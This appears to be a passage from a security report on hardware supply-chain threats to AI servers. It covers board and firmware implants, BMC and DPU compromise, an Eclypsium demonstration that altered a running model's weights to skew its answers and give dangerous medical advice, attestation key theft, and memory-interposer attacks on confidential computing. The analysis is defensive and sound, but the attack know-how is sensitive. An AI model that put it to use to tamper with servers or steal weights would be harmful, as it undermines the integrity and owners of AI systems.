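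There is no confirmed case, but that is only modest evidence that the chips are clean. A well-made trojan passes the tests that buyers normally run, and few buyers destroy expensive accelerators to examine them under a microscope. But a foundry or designer caught sabotaging its customers' chips could lose its business, and many attackers have easier options. Someone with access to a finished server may be able to steal the same model weights by replacing its firmware.

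## Altered boards, components and firmware before delivery

Altering a circuit board is much easier than altering the chip it holds, which requires access to a design team or a foundry. The board maker buys finished parts from many companies and solders them to the surface, so a skilled worker with ordinary repair equipment can replace one. The tracks between the parts are thousands of times wider than the wires in a modern chip, and anyone with the right probe can reach the signals on many of them.

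A saboteur with a soldering iron can alter a single board in a server bound for a particular company, whereas a trojan in a foundry's masks goes into every chip made from them, so any customer might discover it. If one board in a shipment of 1,000 has been altered, a buyer who examines 20 at random has a 2% chance of picking it.

Ordinary acceptance tests miss such changes, as they miss many trojans, because the part still behaves normally. Forensic methods are far better at detecting them but take days to weeks per device, according to Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*. The paper is about microcontrollers, which are small self-contained processors, but inspection time is also a problem for a server board with hundreds of parts.

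### Four kinds of change

An added component can read or change the signal it is connected to, so what an attacker can do with it depends on the signal. The link between an accelerator and the main processor carries the model's weights, but so fast that a tiny chip could store or forward very little of them. A slow line that carries startup code is a better target, because changing a few bytes there can affect everything the machine does afterwards.

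TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher known as Kate attached a small board to the signal line between an NVIDIA chip and its voltage regulator. By briefly disturbing the power during startup, she could change fuses that NVIDIA had locked and switch on memory and computing units that the company had disabled. The card she unlocked was made for cryptocurrency mining, but it contains the same silicon as NVIDIA's A100 data-centre accelerator. Her result suggests that a part added to the board could undo some of the settings fixed at provisioning without changing the chip's circuits.

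A substituted component is in a place where an inspector expects to see a part, and it has the same access as the original. A substitute memory chip can supply different startup code, and a substitute network card can reach the server's main memory. Even an ordinary counterfeit may fail early and make the server unavailable.

An attacker can alter a board's traces, the metal tracks that connect its components, by cutting a connection or joining two that should be separate. A trace has no logic, so it can't wait for a trigger or select data to steal. But changing one can defeat a protection that depends on a single signal, such as a line that blocks writing to a memory chip, or weaken a power connection so that the board fails sooner. An attacker who wants to steal model weights would change a trace mainly to prepare for another attack.

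Replacing firmware leaves no visible trace on the board. The new firmware can access anything the processor running it can access, and an attacker may need only a cable or a network connection to install it. Thummala and colleagues think such changes are most likely to be made during programming, repair and refurbishment, where staff routinely rewrite firmware for legitimate reasons and an extra rewrite goes unnoticed. Secure boot, which checks at startup that the code carries an approved signature, makes firmware harder to replace if the manufacturer has included it and nobody has turned it off.

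### Why the BMC and the network card are such good targets

The BMC has its own processor and operating system and keeps running while the main processors are off. Operators use it to restart the machine, change its settings and install a new operating system. An attacker who controls the BMC can do all of this using its normal functions.

The BMC's software and the code that starts the main processors are both stored in flash memory, and on some servers the BMC can write to both. A security team at NVIDIA assessed one BMC and found an interface that let the BMC directly read and write the flash memory of the host (the server's main processors and their memory). The team used the interface to alter stored settings and turn off secure boot, and confirmed by test that this worked. One altered chip on the board can therefore disable a protection that belongs to another chip.

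Researchers have been finding flaws in BMCs for years. *LightsOut*, a 2026 DEF CON presentation by HD Moore, lists earlier work, including a 2019 project that read a host's memory from the BMC and a 2023 talk in which two NVIDIA researchers presented 18 bugs. Attackers have exploited at least one BMC flaw. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware from the company AMI, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The flaw let a remote attacker bypass the login, and it was reportedly the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. AMI supplies many server makers, so a buyer who switches brands may still have to trust AMI.

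A rented server could also have been altered by its previous customer. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware and returned the machine. When it rented the same server again, the change was still there. IBM responded by rewriting the firmware between customers.

A thief could steal model weights through a network card because it can move data to and from the server's memory without involving the main processor, a method called direct memory access (DMA), and can send that data out of the building. The tray described earlier has four of these cards. Many AI servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system that takes over networking and security work from the host.

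NVIDIA sells its BlueField data processing units (DPUs) as a defence, arguing that an attacker who has taken over the host cannot bypass the security policies the DPU enforces, because the DPU is isolated from the host. It is building the latest version, BlueField-4, into every compute tray of its Vera Rubin racks. To rely on those policies, operators no longer have to trust the host's software, but they do have to trust the DPU's designer, its firmware suppliers and everyone who handles the card before delivery.

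This addition matters because researchers have taken over a DPU. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael report bypassing secure boot on a BlueField-3 and building what they call the first known DPU bootkit. A bootkit is malicious code that runs before the operating system loads. They then used the DPU to attack the host's memory. NVIDIA's argument concerns attackers who start on the host, so this result doesn't contradict it.

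### Interception in transit

The best-documented case of tampering before delivery involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide*. According to the document, the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to its targets, took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged it and sent it on. A photograph shows workers opening a carton with the logo of the US manufacturer Cisco. The document ranks these operations among the most productive of the NSA's hacking division because they gave the agency access to networks that were otherwise hard to enter.

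The NSA wrote this description for its own staff, so it deserves more weight than a rival's accusation. It shows that interception worked and that the NSA did it more than once. The published pages do not show how many devices the agency altered, or whether the implants were usually extra hardware or replaced firmware. Cisco said it did not work with governments to weaken its products, and the interception described in the document would not have needed its help. The breaking coalition was the NSA alone, or the NSA and a carrier if the agency needed one to divert the parcel.

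Cisco's response shows how a defence can increase the number of people needed for an attack while everyone who had to be trusted before still must be. In 2015 its security chief, John Stewart, said the company shipped some orders for sensitive customers to addresses unconnected with those customers. A carrier could still open a box but could no longer tell from the label who the customer was. To target a particular customer, the carrier would need an accomplice who knew about the order, or would have to tamper with many boxes and risk discovery more.

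### The disputed Supermicro implants

The most famous claim about altered server boards remains unproven. In *The Big Hack* (Bloomberg Businessweek, October 2018), Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley wrote that Chinese military operatives had pressed factories in China to add a chip about the size of a grain of rice to boards made for Supermicro, an American server company that now sells many AI servers. Almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had reportedly received such boards. They said the chip was connected to the baseboard management controller (BMC), which let it fetch more code over the internet and prepare the server to run it.

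Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested samples of its boards, including types it had sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware.

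Bloomberg attributed its account to 17 people, almost all anonymous, and stood by it. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor and one of the few experts named in the article, was uneasy with the story. He told the podcast *Risky Business* that he had explained to the reporters how such implants could work in theory, and was surprised by how closely the published story matched his explanation.

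The attack was technically plausible. At a conference in December 2018, the researcher Trammell Hudson presented a prototype implant for a Supermicro board. The implant altered the BMC's firmware as the BMC read it from flash memory. His work answered critics who thought such a small part could not do anything useful, but it is not evidence that anyone had put one in a product.

In February 2021 Robertson and Riley published a follow-up, *The Long Hack*, for which Bloomberg said it had interviewed more than 50 people. It reported that in 2010 the US Defense Department found servers that were sending data to China because of code hidden in their startup firmware. It also reported that in 2014 Intel traced an intrusion to malware downloaded from Supermicro's update site, and that the FBI warned several companies about extra chips on Supermicro boards. Supermicro rejected the article as a collection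 of inaccurate allegations.

The 2021 article has better sources than the original because some of them gave their names. Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip company Altera, said he heard about an added chip at an FBI briefing in 2015. But he was repeating what officials had told him and did not claim to have examined a board. Only one of the three cases involves added hardware. The other two involve firmware and software updates, and are easier to believe because they require less of the attacker.

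The claims in both articles therefore remain allegations, which the companies deny. Clean samples cannot disprove them, because a saboteur may alter very few boards. But the 2018 story described an operation that reached dozens of companies, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board from it. The lack of a board from an operation that large counts against the story, though governments may have reasons to keep such evidence secret.

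### When the seller is the attacker

The NSA altered other companies' products, but the attacker in September 2024 sold the sabotaged devices itself. On 17 September thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded within minutes of each other, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Two months later the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

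The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said that BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest, had made them under licence. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was a front for Israeli intelligence and that the explosives were in the batteries. The sabotage and Israel's responsibility are well documented, but the exact chain of companies is less certain because much of the evidence for it comes from anonymous officials, and BAC's director said that she was only an intermediary.

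Most supply-chain checks would not have caught the sabotaged pagers. Nobody had to intercept a parcel or bribe a worker, and a seal on the carton would have been genuine. Comparing one pager with another from the same batch would have revealed nothing if both were sabotaged. The devices also worked as pagers, so they passed functional tests. The front company was a breaking coalition of one, meaning it could sabotage the pagers without another party's help. Gold Apollo's name gave the buyer confidence in the pagers, although Gold Apollo said it had not made them.

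There is no known equivalent for AI servers, and a front company would struggle to imitate NVIDIA or its main assemblers because large buyers deal with them directly. It would have a better chance selling power supplies, cables, spare parts or second-hand accelerators. Shortages would help such a company, because a buyer that can't get parts from its usual supplier may turn to one it knows less well. TechRadar describes high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out.

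The pager attack also differs from espionage in its purpose. It could happen only once, and the attacker accepted that everyone would learn of it. A saboteur who wants to halt a data centre on a particular day has to keep an implant hidden only until then, not for the months a spy would need to steal model weights.

### Changing a model's answers through its hardware

In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated what control of a DPU or BMC could do to an AI model. CNN's report, carried by Scripps News, describes two tests on an NVIDIA platform. In one, the researchers changed the model's weights remotely and greatly raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the model advised a user who asked about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Garland (2026) gives the company's own account in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, presenting the work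 as a partnership with NVIDIA and emphasising that traditional security controls would not detect the compromise.

The method relies on DMA, which lets an attacker who controls the DPU read and modify code and data in the server's memory, including the weights of a running model. The stored copy need not change, so an owner who checked the file on disk could find it intact while the running model gave altered answers. Reloading the model should restore the correct weights, but an attacker who still controlled the DPU could change them again. The examples concern correctness, but the ability to read memory also threatens confidentiality.

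The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings must be off. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute, which presumably doesn't include the time needed to get onto that network. Geller (2026) writes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one component could let an adversary change the weights. That claim goes further than the reported demonstration, which used the DPU and the BMC. Many other server parts, such as fans, have no comparable access to memory.

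NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. FitzPatrick, who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt the results but considered the attacks fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. The target is new, since earlier attackers used such access to steal passwords or take over an operating system, while Eclypsium used it to alter a model's advice.

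How serious this is depends largely on how often the protections are off. The usual protection is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes different attacks from 2026, in which researchers took control of a host through the memory of two NVIDIA graphics cards. Those attacks also required the IOMMU to be disabled, which he reports is the default in the startup settings. If that holds for many servers, an attacker may find the protection off because nobody turned it on. Operators of large AI clusters may well configure their machines more carefully, and Eclypsium itself says that how well the controls work depends on how people configure and use them.

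Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result. In 2025 it launched a product that monitors the hardware and firmware of AI data centres, including NVIDIA servers, and later that year it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups, according to a press release from Eclypsium (2025). It gains if buyers worry about this kind of attack, but it also has reason to stay on good terms with NVIDIA, which sells the DPUs. Outside opinions are therefore especially useful. A second reviewer, Dominic Rizzo of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, agreed that Eclypsium had described a general attack path on modern infrastructure. Neither reviewer's opinion shows how reliably the method would work on other models.

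Eclypsium's attacker gets in over a network after the server is installed, but a dishonest assembler or carrier could get the same access without the network by loading altered firmware onto the DPU before delivery. The attacker would still have to get past the memory protections. However, NVIDIA's own team used a BMC to turn off secure boot, and an attacker who also altered the BMC might be able to turn off other protections the same way. Nobody appears to have demonstrated an attack that combines altered DPU firmware with an altered BMC.

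### Whether an attacker needs added hardware

Many security engineers think hardware implants are hardly worth the trouble. FitzPatrick said of Bloomberg's story in 2018 that firmware and software offered easier ways to reach the same result. An implant has to fit a particular board, and it may stop working if the manufacturer revises the design. Somebody has to install it by hand or corrupt a factory. If the victim finds it, they have physical evidence, and every similar board becomes suspect. A flaw in BMC firmware takes far less effort to exploit. The attacker can use it from another country, on thousands of machines from several brands, and the victim may take it for an ordinary bug.

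A hardware implant survives when the owner reinstalls the software, and altered firmware survives many of the same measures. iLOBleed, a firmware implant that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported in 2021, infected the management controller of HP servers and blocked firmware updates while pretending to install them. The table shows what each kind of change normally survives.

| Location of the malicious change | Owner reinstalls the operating system | Owner rewrites the firmware | Owner replaces the board |
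|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Removed | Survives | Survives on the disk |
| BMC firmware | Survives | Removed, unless the malicious code fakes the update | Removed |
| Added component on the board | Survives | Survives | Removed |
| Accelerator chip | Survives | Survives | Survives if the chip or its module moves to the new board |

An added component is therefore more useful to an attacker than altered firmware only when the owner properly rewrites or verifies the firmware. Few victims of an ordinary intrusion do this, since it may require connecting equipment directly to the flash chip.

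The other reply is that tampering before delivery can reach isolated sites. An attacker can't exploit a BMC flaw remotely if the BMC's network has no outside connection, but the owner will bring an altered server inside. This is a strong reason for an attacker to tamper before delivery, and the NSA document supports it. It is a weaker reason to add hardware, because a carrier could replace the firmware instead and reach the site in the same way.

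Isolation also hinders theft more than sabotage. A thief needs a way to get the weights out, but an implant can corrupt results or stop the machine without a connection, triggered by a timer or by something it detects in the data.

Most data centres will probably remain easier to attack through firmware than through added hardware, especially where operators are slow to fix known flaws. A hardware implant makes most sense against an owner who isolates the management network, installs updates promptly and verifies the firmware every time a server starts. Developers of the most valuable models have the strongest reasons to take those precautions, so they are the most likely targets for an implant.

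## Attestation and the parties it leaves trusted

Attestation lets owners verify a server's firmware remotely at every start. They are rarely near the server, which may be in a cloud provider's building. The device signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, and the owner examines the statement before sending anything valuable. For example, a developer who rents a server might upload model weights only if the provider's staff can't read them. Attestation gives the developer better evidence of what the machine is running than the provider's word, but that evidence is reliable only if the companies that made the chip and its keys are trustworthy.

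### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation starts with a secret key that belongs to one chip. At provisioning, staff can create the key on another computer and load it into the chip, which is called key injection. *ZTEE*, an analysis by the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, warns that whoever creates the key this way can keep a copy. A chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise and store it in fuses, as the security processor in Apple's consumer devices does. It can also use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives the key from the chip's manufacturing irregularities each time the chip starts.

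Generating the key on the chip removes the provisioning staff's easiest opportunity to copy it, but other parties might still obtain it. A foundry that has weakened the random number generator could guess the key. As many as ten parties may handle a chip between fabrication and delivery, according to Flashbots, and any of them might try to read a key already inside. Generating the key only after the chip reaches its operator would leave most of them no key to read, but someone would then have to confirm that the new key belongs to a genuine chip.

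The next step is secure boot, in which code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on. The fixed code and the circuits around it are the root of trust, which everyone assumes works correctly. Petrie and Aarne also describe rollback protection, in which the chip rejects firmware older than a version number stored in its secure memory. Without this protection, an attacker could install an old version that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature.

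Secure boot stops a carrier, technician or operator from simply replacing the firmware. Anyone with the firmware signing key, including a thief who copied it, can still do so, because the chip runs anything that carries the right signature. Provisioning staff must also be trusted, since they load the settings that turn secure boot on and determine whose signatures the chip accepts. Petrie and Aarne note that a physical attack can also make a chip without the right protections accept unsigned firmware, by briefly disturbing its voltage during the signature check. A common defence is to repeat the check and compare the results.

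Secure boot gives a distant customer no evidence of what the machine is running, so the chip also measures each piece of software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the code changes. Measurement stops a cloud administrator from secretly running an outdated version or adding a monitoring program to the customer's environment. The customer compares the hash with a list of expected values, which for closed firmware comes from the manufacturer. A match then shows that the chip runs the code the manufacturer intended, but not that the code is good. Flashbots points out that outsiders can't audit the microcode, the processor's lowest-level code, on which Intel's protected environments depend.

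The chip puts the measurements into a report and signs it. The report normally contains a random number that the customer has just sent, so the operator can't present a report from before the machine changed. It can also include a public key made for the session. The developer encrypts the weights with that key, so only the holder of the matching secret key can read them.

Finally, the developer or an attestation service checks the signature against certificates in which the manufacturer states that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. An operator without the chip's key can't forge a report that passes, but the manufacturer can, by issuing a certificate for a key that belongs to no chip. A dishonest attestation service could also approve a false report. One company often holds several of these roles. Intel designs and fabricates the processors behind SGX and TDX, its two kinds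 of protected environment, and runs the attestation service for them. This leaves the customer with fewer companies to trust, but Intel could defeat the check in several ways without an accomplice.

### What a genuine certificate leaves open

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions behind trust in a chip with a trusted execution environment (TEE). The design must be secure, and the factory must have followed it. Nobody may have learned the root key during manufacture or be able to extract it cheaply afterwards. Computations must not leak secrets through side effects such as power use, and nobody may be able to forge attestation reports. A certificate records only that the manufacturer associates a certain key with a certain chip, so it doesn't prove any of these assumptions.

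Suppose a foundry has altered the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected memory. The altered chip goes through provisioning like any other and receives a key and a certificate. It starts the correct firmware and measures it correctly, because the hash covers only the code, not the circuits that run it. Every statement in the signed report is true, but the chip still lets one customer read another's data. Only a physical comparison of the chip with its design could reveal the change.

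A copied key is worse, because the attacker no longer needs the genuine chip. Anyone with the copy can write a report that lists the expected measurements, sign it on an ordinary computer and pass the check. Secure boot and measurement can't help, since they operate inside a chip that the attacker isn't using. The developer then encrypts the weights for what appears to be a protected environment, and the attacker has the key to decrypt them.

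The attacker must still get the developer to connect to the wrong machine. A dishonest tester who copied keys would therefore need help from the operator or from someone who could divert the developer's traffic, so the breaking coalition might be {tester, operator}. An operator who extracts a key from a machine it already owns can act alone. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

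Attackers can sometimes extract a chip's signing secrets without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Milan server processors. The researchers exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the processor's security coprocessor, then read the seed of the chip's signing key from fuses with weak access controls. AMD's processors derive that key from the seed and the firmware version. An attacker with the seed can therefore compute the key for a newer, repaired version and claim to be running it, so a firmware update does not restore trust in the chip.

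### What open designs let outsiders check

A company can make its root of trust easier to examine by publishing the design. OpenTitan, which Google started with the British non-profit lowRISC, is an open design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a smaller block that designers build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. Caliptra holds the device's identity and measures the first firmware.

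Anyone can read the circuit descriptions of both, simulate them and look for mistakes. Flashbots notes that existing tools can test some defences against leaks through power use from such descriptions alone. Where the firmware is also public, an outsider can in principle compile it and check whether its hash matches the one in a report. The customer then knows what the measured code does without relying on the manufacturer's description. A designer could still plant a backdoor, but every outside reader would have to miss it.

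Outsiders can't check that the chip they receive matches the published design. Flashbots describes OpenTitan as only partly open, because its final layout is secret. A layout contains details of the foundry's manufacturing process, which foundries protect by contract. Flashbots found no foundry with an open process more advanced than 130 nanometres, decades behind current accelerators, and estimates that making the same chip at 130 rather than 28 nanometres can cost 20 times as much. Outsiders therefore still have to trust the foundry, and they also have to trust the staff who provision the keys.

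Buyers of an accelerator that includes Caliptra must also trust its designer. The designer could include the Caliptra block exactly as published and hide a trojan elsewhere on the die, where the circuits for arithmetic and memory access remain confidential. It could also alter the block itself, which a buyer could not detect by reading the public code.

### Joining a processor to an accelerator

Attestation lets a customer check which software has started, but it doesn't stop an administrator from reading the machine's memory while the software runs. Confidential computing adds that protection by running the work in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the operator's software can't access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this arrangement as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The cloud provider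 still runs the machine, but the processor's manufacturer is responsible for keeping the provider out.

An AI server needs this protection on both its processors and its accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. Intel's TDX runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the provider's software never receives. The accelerators start in a confidential mode and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor over the PCIe connection and with one another over NVLink. The customer checks one report from the Intel processor and another from the NVIDIA accelerator, which releases its session keys only after the certificates pass.

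The cloud administrator and other customers on the same machine can no longer read the weights through software. The owner of the weights must still trust NVIDIA, its foundries and the people who sign its firmware. The owner must now also trust Intel, because the weights pass through Intel's processor on the way to the accelerator. {NVIDIA} and {Intel} are each a breaking coalition, so adding a second attested chip adds a second company that could leak the weights on its own.

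Large models need many accelerators, and NVIDIA has extended its protection to groups of them in stages. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Hopper-generation H100 encrypts neither NVLink traffic nor its own memory. On Hopper machines, a customer who wanted several linked accelerators had to take the whole attached group, so that nobody else shared the links. The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink, which lets a provider divide one machine among several customers. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested this on a server with eight B300 accelerators. The provider could assign them in sets of one, two, four or eight, and customers on separate sets could run at the same time.

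The provider runs Fabric Manager, NVIDIA software that configures the switches connecting the accelerators. Yin and Wang also found that the customer can't yet get signed evidence of which version is running or how it has set the switches. Encryption should limit what a misdirected message reveals, so the administrator's control over the switches probably threatens availability more than confidentiality.

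Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the accelerator's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does, and Asad and Grunseid describe weights in that memory as encrypted. Yin and Wang, citing an analysis of the architecture, write that the chip blocks unauthorised access to the memory without encrypting it. Their account is more specific and fits their measurements. Large calculations ran at 99.8% of normal speed, though a fast encryption circuit might slow them just as little. If Yin and Wang are right, anyone who can tap the memory inside the accelerator's package could read the weights, but this is much harder than tapping a module in a slot.

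Neither performance study measured traffic between accelerators in different servers, which the largest training runs depend on. NVIDIA claims its next platform, Vera Rubin, provides the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the 72-accelerator version encrypts every connection among its accelerators and 36 processors. Several cloud providers are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA also designs the rack's processors, so the customer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD for them. Nobody appears to have published an independent security test of the platform.

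### What encryption costs

Operators may leave protection off if it slows their machines too much. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much work an H100 would have to do to encrypt its own traffic, as part of a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), an open design that would monitor an accelerator and protect it from tampering. The common cipher AES-256 needs about 50 operations per byte, from 14 rounds of roughly four operations each. Checking that nobody has changed the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the share of its capacity that encryption would take is:

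share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Connection | Data per second | Share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the processor | 128 GB | About 0.5% |
| NVLink, to other accelerators | 900 GB | About 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB | About 11% |

In the original calculation for PCIe, the bandwidth is misprinted as 3,000 GB per second, which is the figure for memory, but the answer of 0.5% corresponds to 128 GB per second. All three results are order-of-magnitude estimates. A dedicated encryption circuit could do the work more efficiently than the accelerator's general arithmetic units.

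On newer machines, measured slowdowns from confidential mode depend more on how the software moves data than on the encryption calculations. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed language models answering users by 1% to 3% when they were well configured and by 30% to 40% with unsuitable settings. Training on eight accelerators slowed by 10% to 13%, all of it from encrypted communication among them. Yin and Wang measured speed losses of 13% to 27% on the B300 when models were answering users. Each copy between processor and accelerator had a fixed set-up delay, and copies that would normally overlap had to wait for one another. Turning off the processor's fastest encryption instructions reduced the transfer rate by only 3.4%, so the cipher was not the main limit. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test.

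Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang say their headline figures come from single runs. But both studies found that better software removes much of the slowdown. Speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the protection off, at least when a model is answering users.

### Old data that still decrypts

The customer's random number keeps an operator from reusing an old attestation report. The main memory of current Intel and AMD servers has no equivalent protection against someone with physical access. The processor encrypts each block of data before sending it to the memory modules, and the result depends on only three things:

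ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires both times. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major cause of the physical attacks published in 2025. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the data directly, but can watch the memory while a program handles known values, learn which ciphertext stands for which value, and recognise those values when they appear again.

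An attacker who can also write to memory can replay old data. Suppose a block contains a 1 while a program has permission to export a secret, and a 0 after the permission ends. The attacker records the encrypted 1 and later writes it over the encrypted 0. The processor decrypts it without error and reads 1. Storing a cryptographic checksum beside the data wouldn't reveal the swap, because the attacker can restore the old data and its matching checksum together.

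To detect replay, the processor must check that each block it reads is the newest version, a property called freshness. It can give every block a counter that increases with each write and include the counter in the encryption. The counters must also be protected from replay, but there are too many to keep inside the processor. A common solution is to protect them with a tree of checksums and keep only the top checksum in the processor. Reading a block may then require several extra reads to check the branches above it.

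Intel's older version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that it protected at most 512 MB of memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. With one counter per 64-byte block, full freshness protection would need about 17 billion counters for 1 TB, compared with about 8 million for 512 MB. Manufacturers chose capacity and speed over freshness, and *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance.

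### Cheap hardware between processor and memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three inexpensive attacks that exploit this choice. The attacks use a memory interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
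| What the interposer does | Redirects reads and writes | Observes traffic | Observes traffic |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | Access to protected memory | An attestation key | Attestation keys, plus signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that appears harmless. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, so a check of the memory at startup would find nothing wrong. The researchers said that it then turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven says an attacker might gain the necessary access through maintenance staff or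 government interception.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observes data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it extracted the key SGX uses to sign its attestations. Early coverage by TechRadar suggested that machines with DDR5 memory or TDX were less vulnerable to the methods used in the first two attacks, but TEE.fail later succeeded against both DDR5 machines and TDX.

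Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine as it produced a single signature. Software that signs a message often prepares a table of intermediate values and looks up entries according to the digits of its secret key. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry, then worked out the digits by watching which ciphertexts appeared during signing. Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date. With the stolen key, they could sign reports for environments that did not exist.

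The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection, without breaking the accelerator. They presented a genuine report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own. The customer relies on the processor's report to show that a protected environment is using the accelerator, and the team had forged that report. Joint attestation can therefore fail completely when either manufacturer's key leaks, even if the other chip works perfectly.

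TEE.fail requires both physical access to a server and control of its operating system, which the researchers changed so that the data they wanted would pass through the memory module they were watching. A cloud operator has both and can mount the attack alone. A repair technician who can only open the case would need an administrator as an accomplice or another way into the software, such as an altered BMC. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping memory at about $170,000. TEE.fail's equipment costs under $1,000, which removes one of the few practical obstacles for a dishonest operator.

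Intel responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality, and no protection against replay, when the attacker has physical access. It did not plan to list the attacks as official vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity mode on newer processors that can help against redirected addresses, but that mode wouldn't stop an interposer that reads memory traffic without altering it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope and named the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise excluded physical attacks and announced no plans for a fix.

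The companies had published these limits before the attacks. But many customers adopted confidential computing so that they would not have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. The protection still works against an administrator with only remote access, which is valuable because remote intrusions are easier to carry out on many machines than physical attacks. An operator willing to attach hardware to its own servers can again break the protection alone.

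By late 2026 the processors' memory encryption still had the same weakness. Intel had told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update couldn't change the encryption circuit, and *TEE Anchor* described waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. Users have instead changed what evidence they accept. Several blockchain projects are introducing checks that a processor is in a known cloud provider's data centre, or accepting reports only from processors on an approved list. These checks exclude an unknown person with a server at home, but they require the customer to trust the cloud provider's physical security and the staff who can open its machines.

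Customers using Vera Rubin still depend on their contract with the cloud provider, because it governs who may open the server. VentureBeat presents Vera Rubin as a way to verify security cryptographically instead of relying on that contract. Vera Rubin encrypts more connections, which makes eavesdropping harder, but the memory traffic that researchers tapped in 2025 was also encrypted.

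## Maintenance access and sealed enclosures

Maintenance and repair workers, as well as operators, have physical access to servers. Technicians open the case to replace parts, contractors service the power and cooling, and depots repair boards that have been removed. Any of them could fit a memory interposer or, with much less skill, stop the machine. Data centres guard against this with rules about who may touch the hardware and, more rarely, with enclosures that reveal tampering or react to it.

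### What maintenance staff can do

Repair work can hide sabotage because it involves opening a machine and changing what is inside. A technician who replaces a failed network card with an altered one leaves a maintenance record that looks normal. The technician could also connect a device to a debugging port or rewrite a controller's firmware while the case is open. Harris and Harris (2025) note in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the AI security company Gladstone AI, that data centres constantly need new components for maintenance, upgrades and repairs. A saboteur who did not tamper with the original delivery therefore has more chances for as long as the data centre operates.

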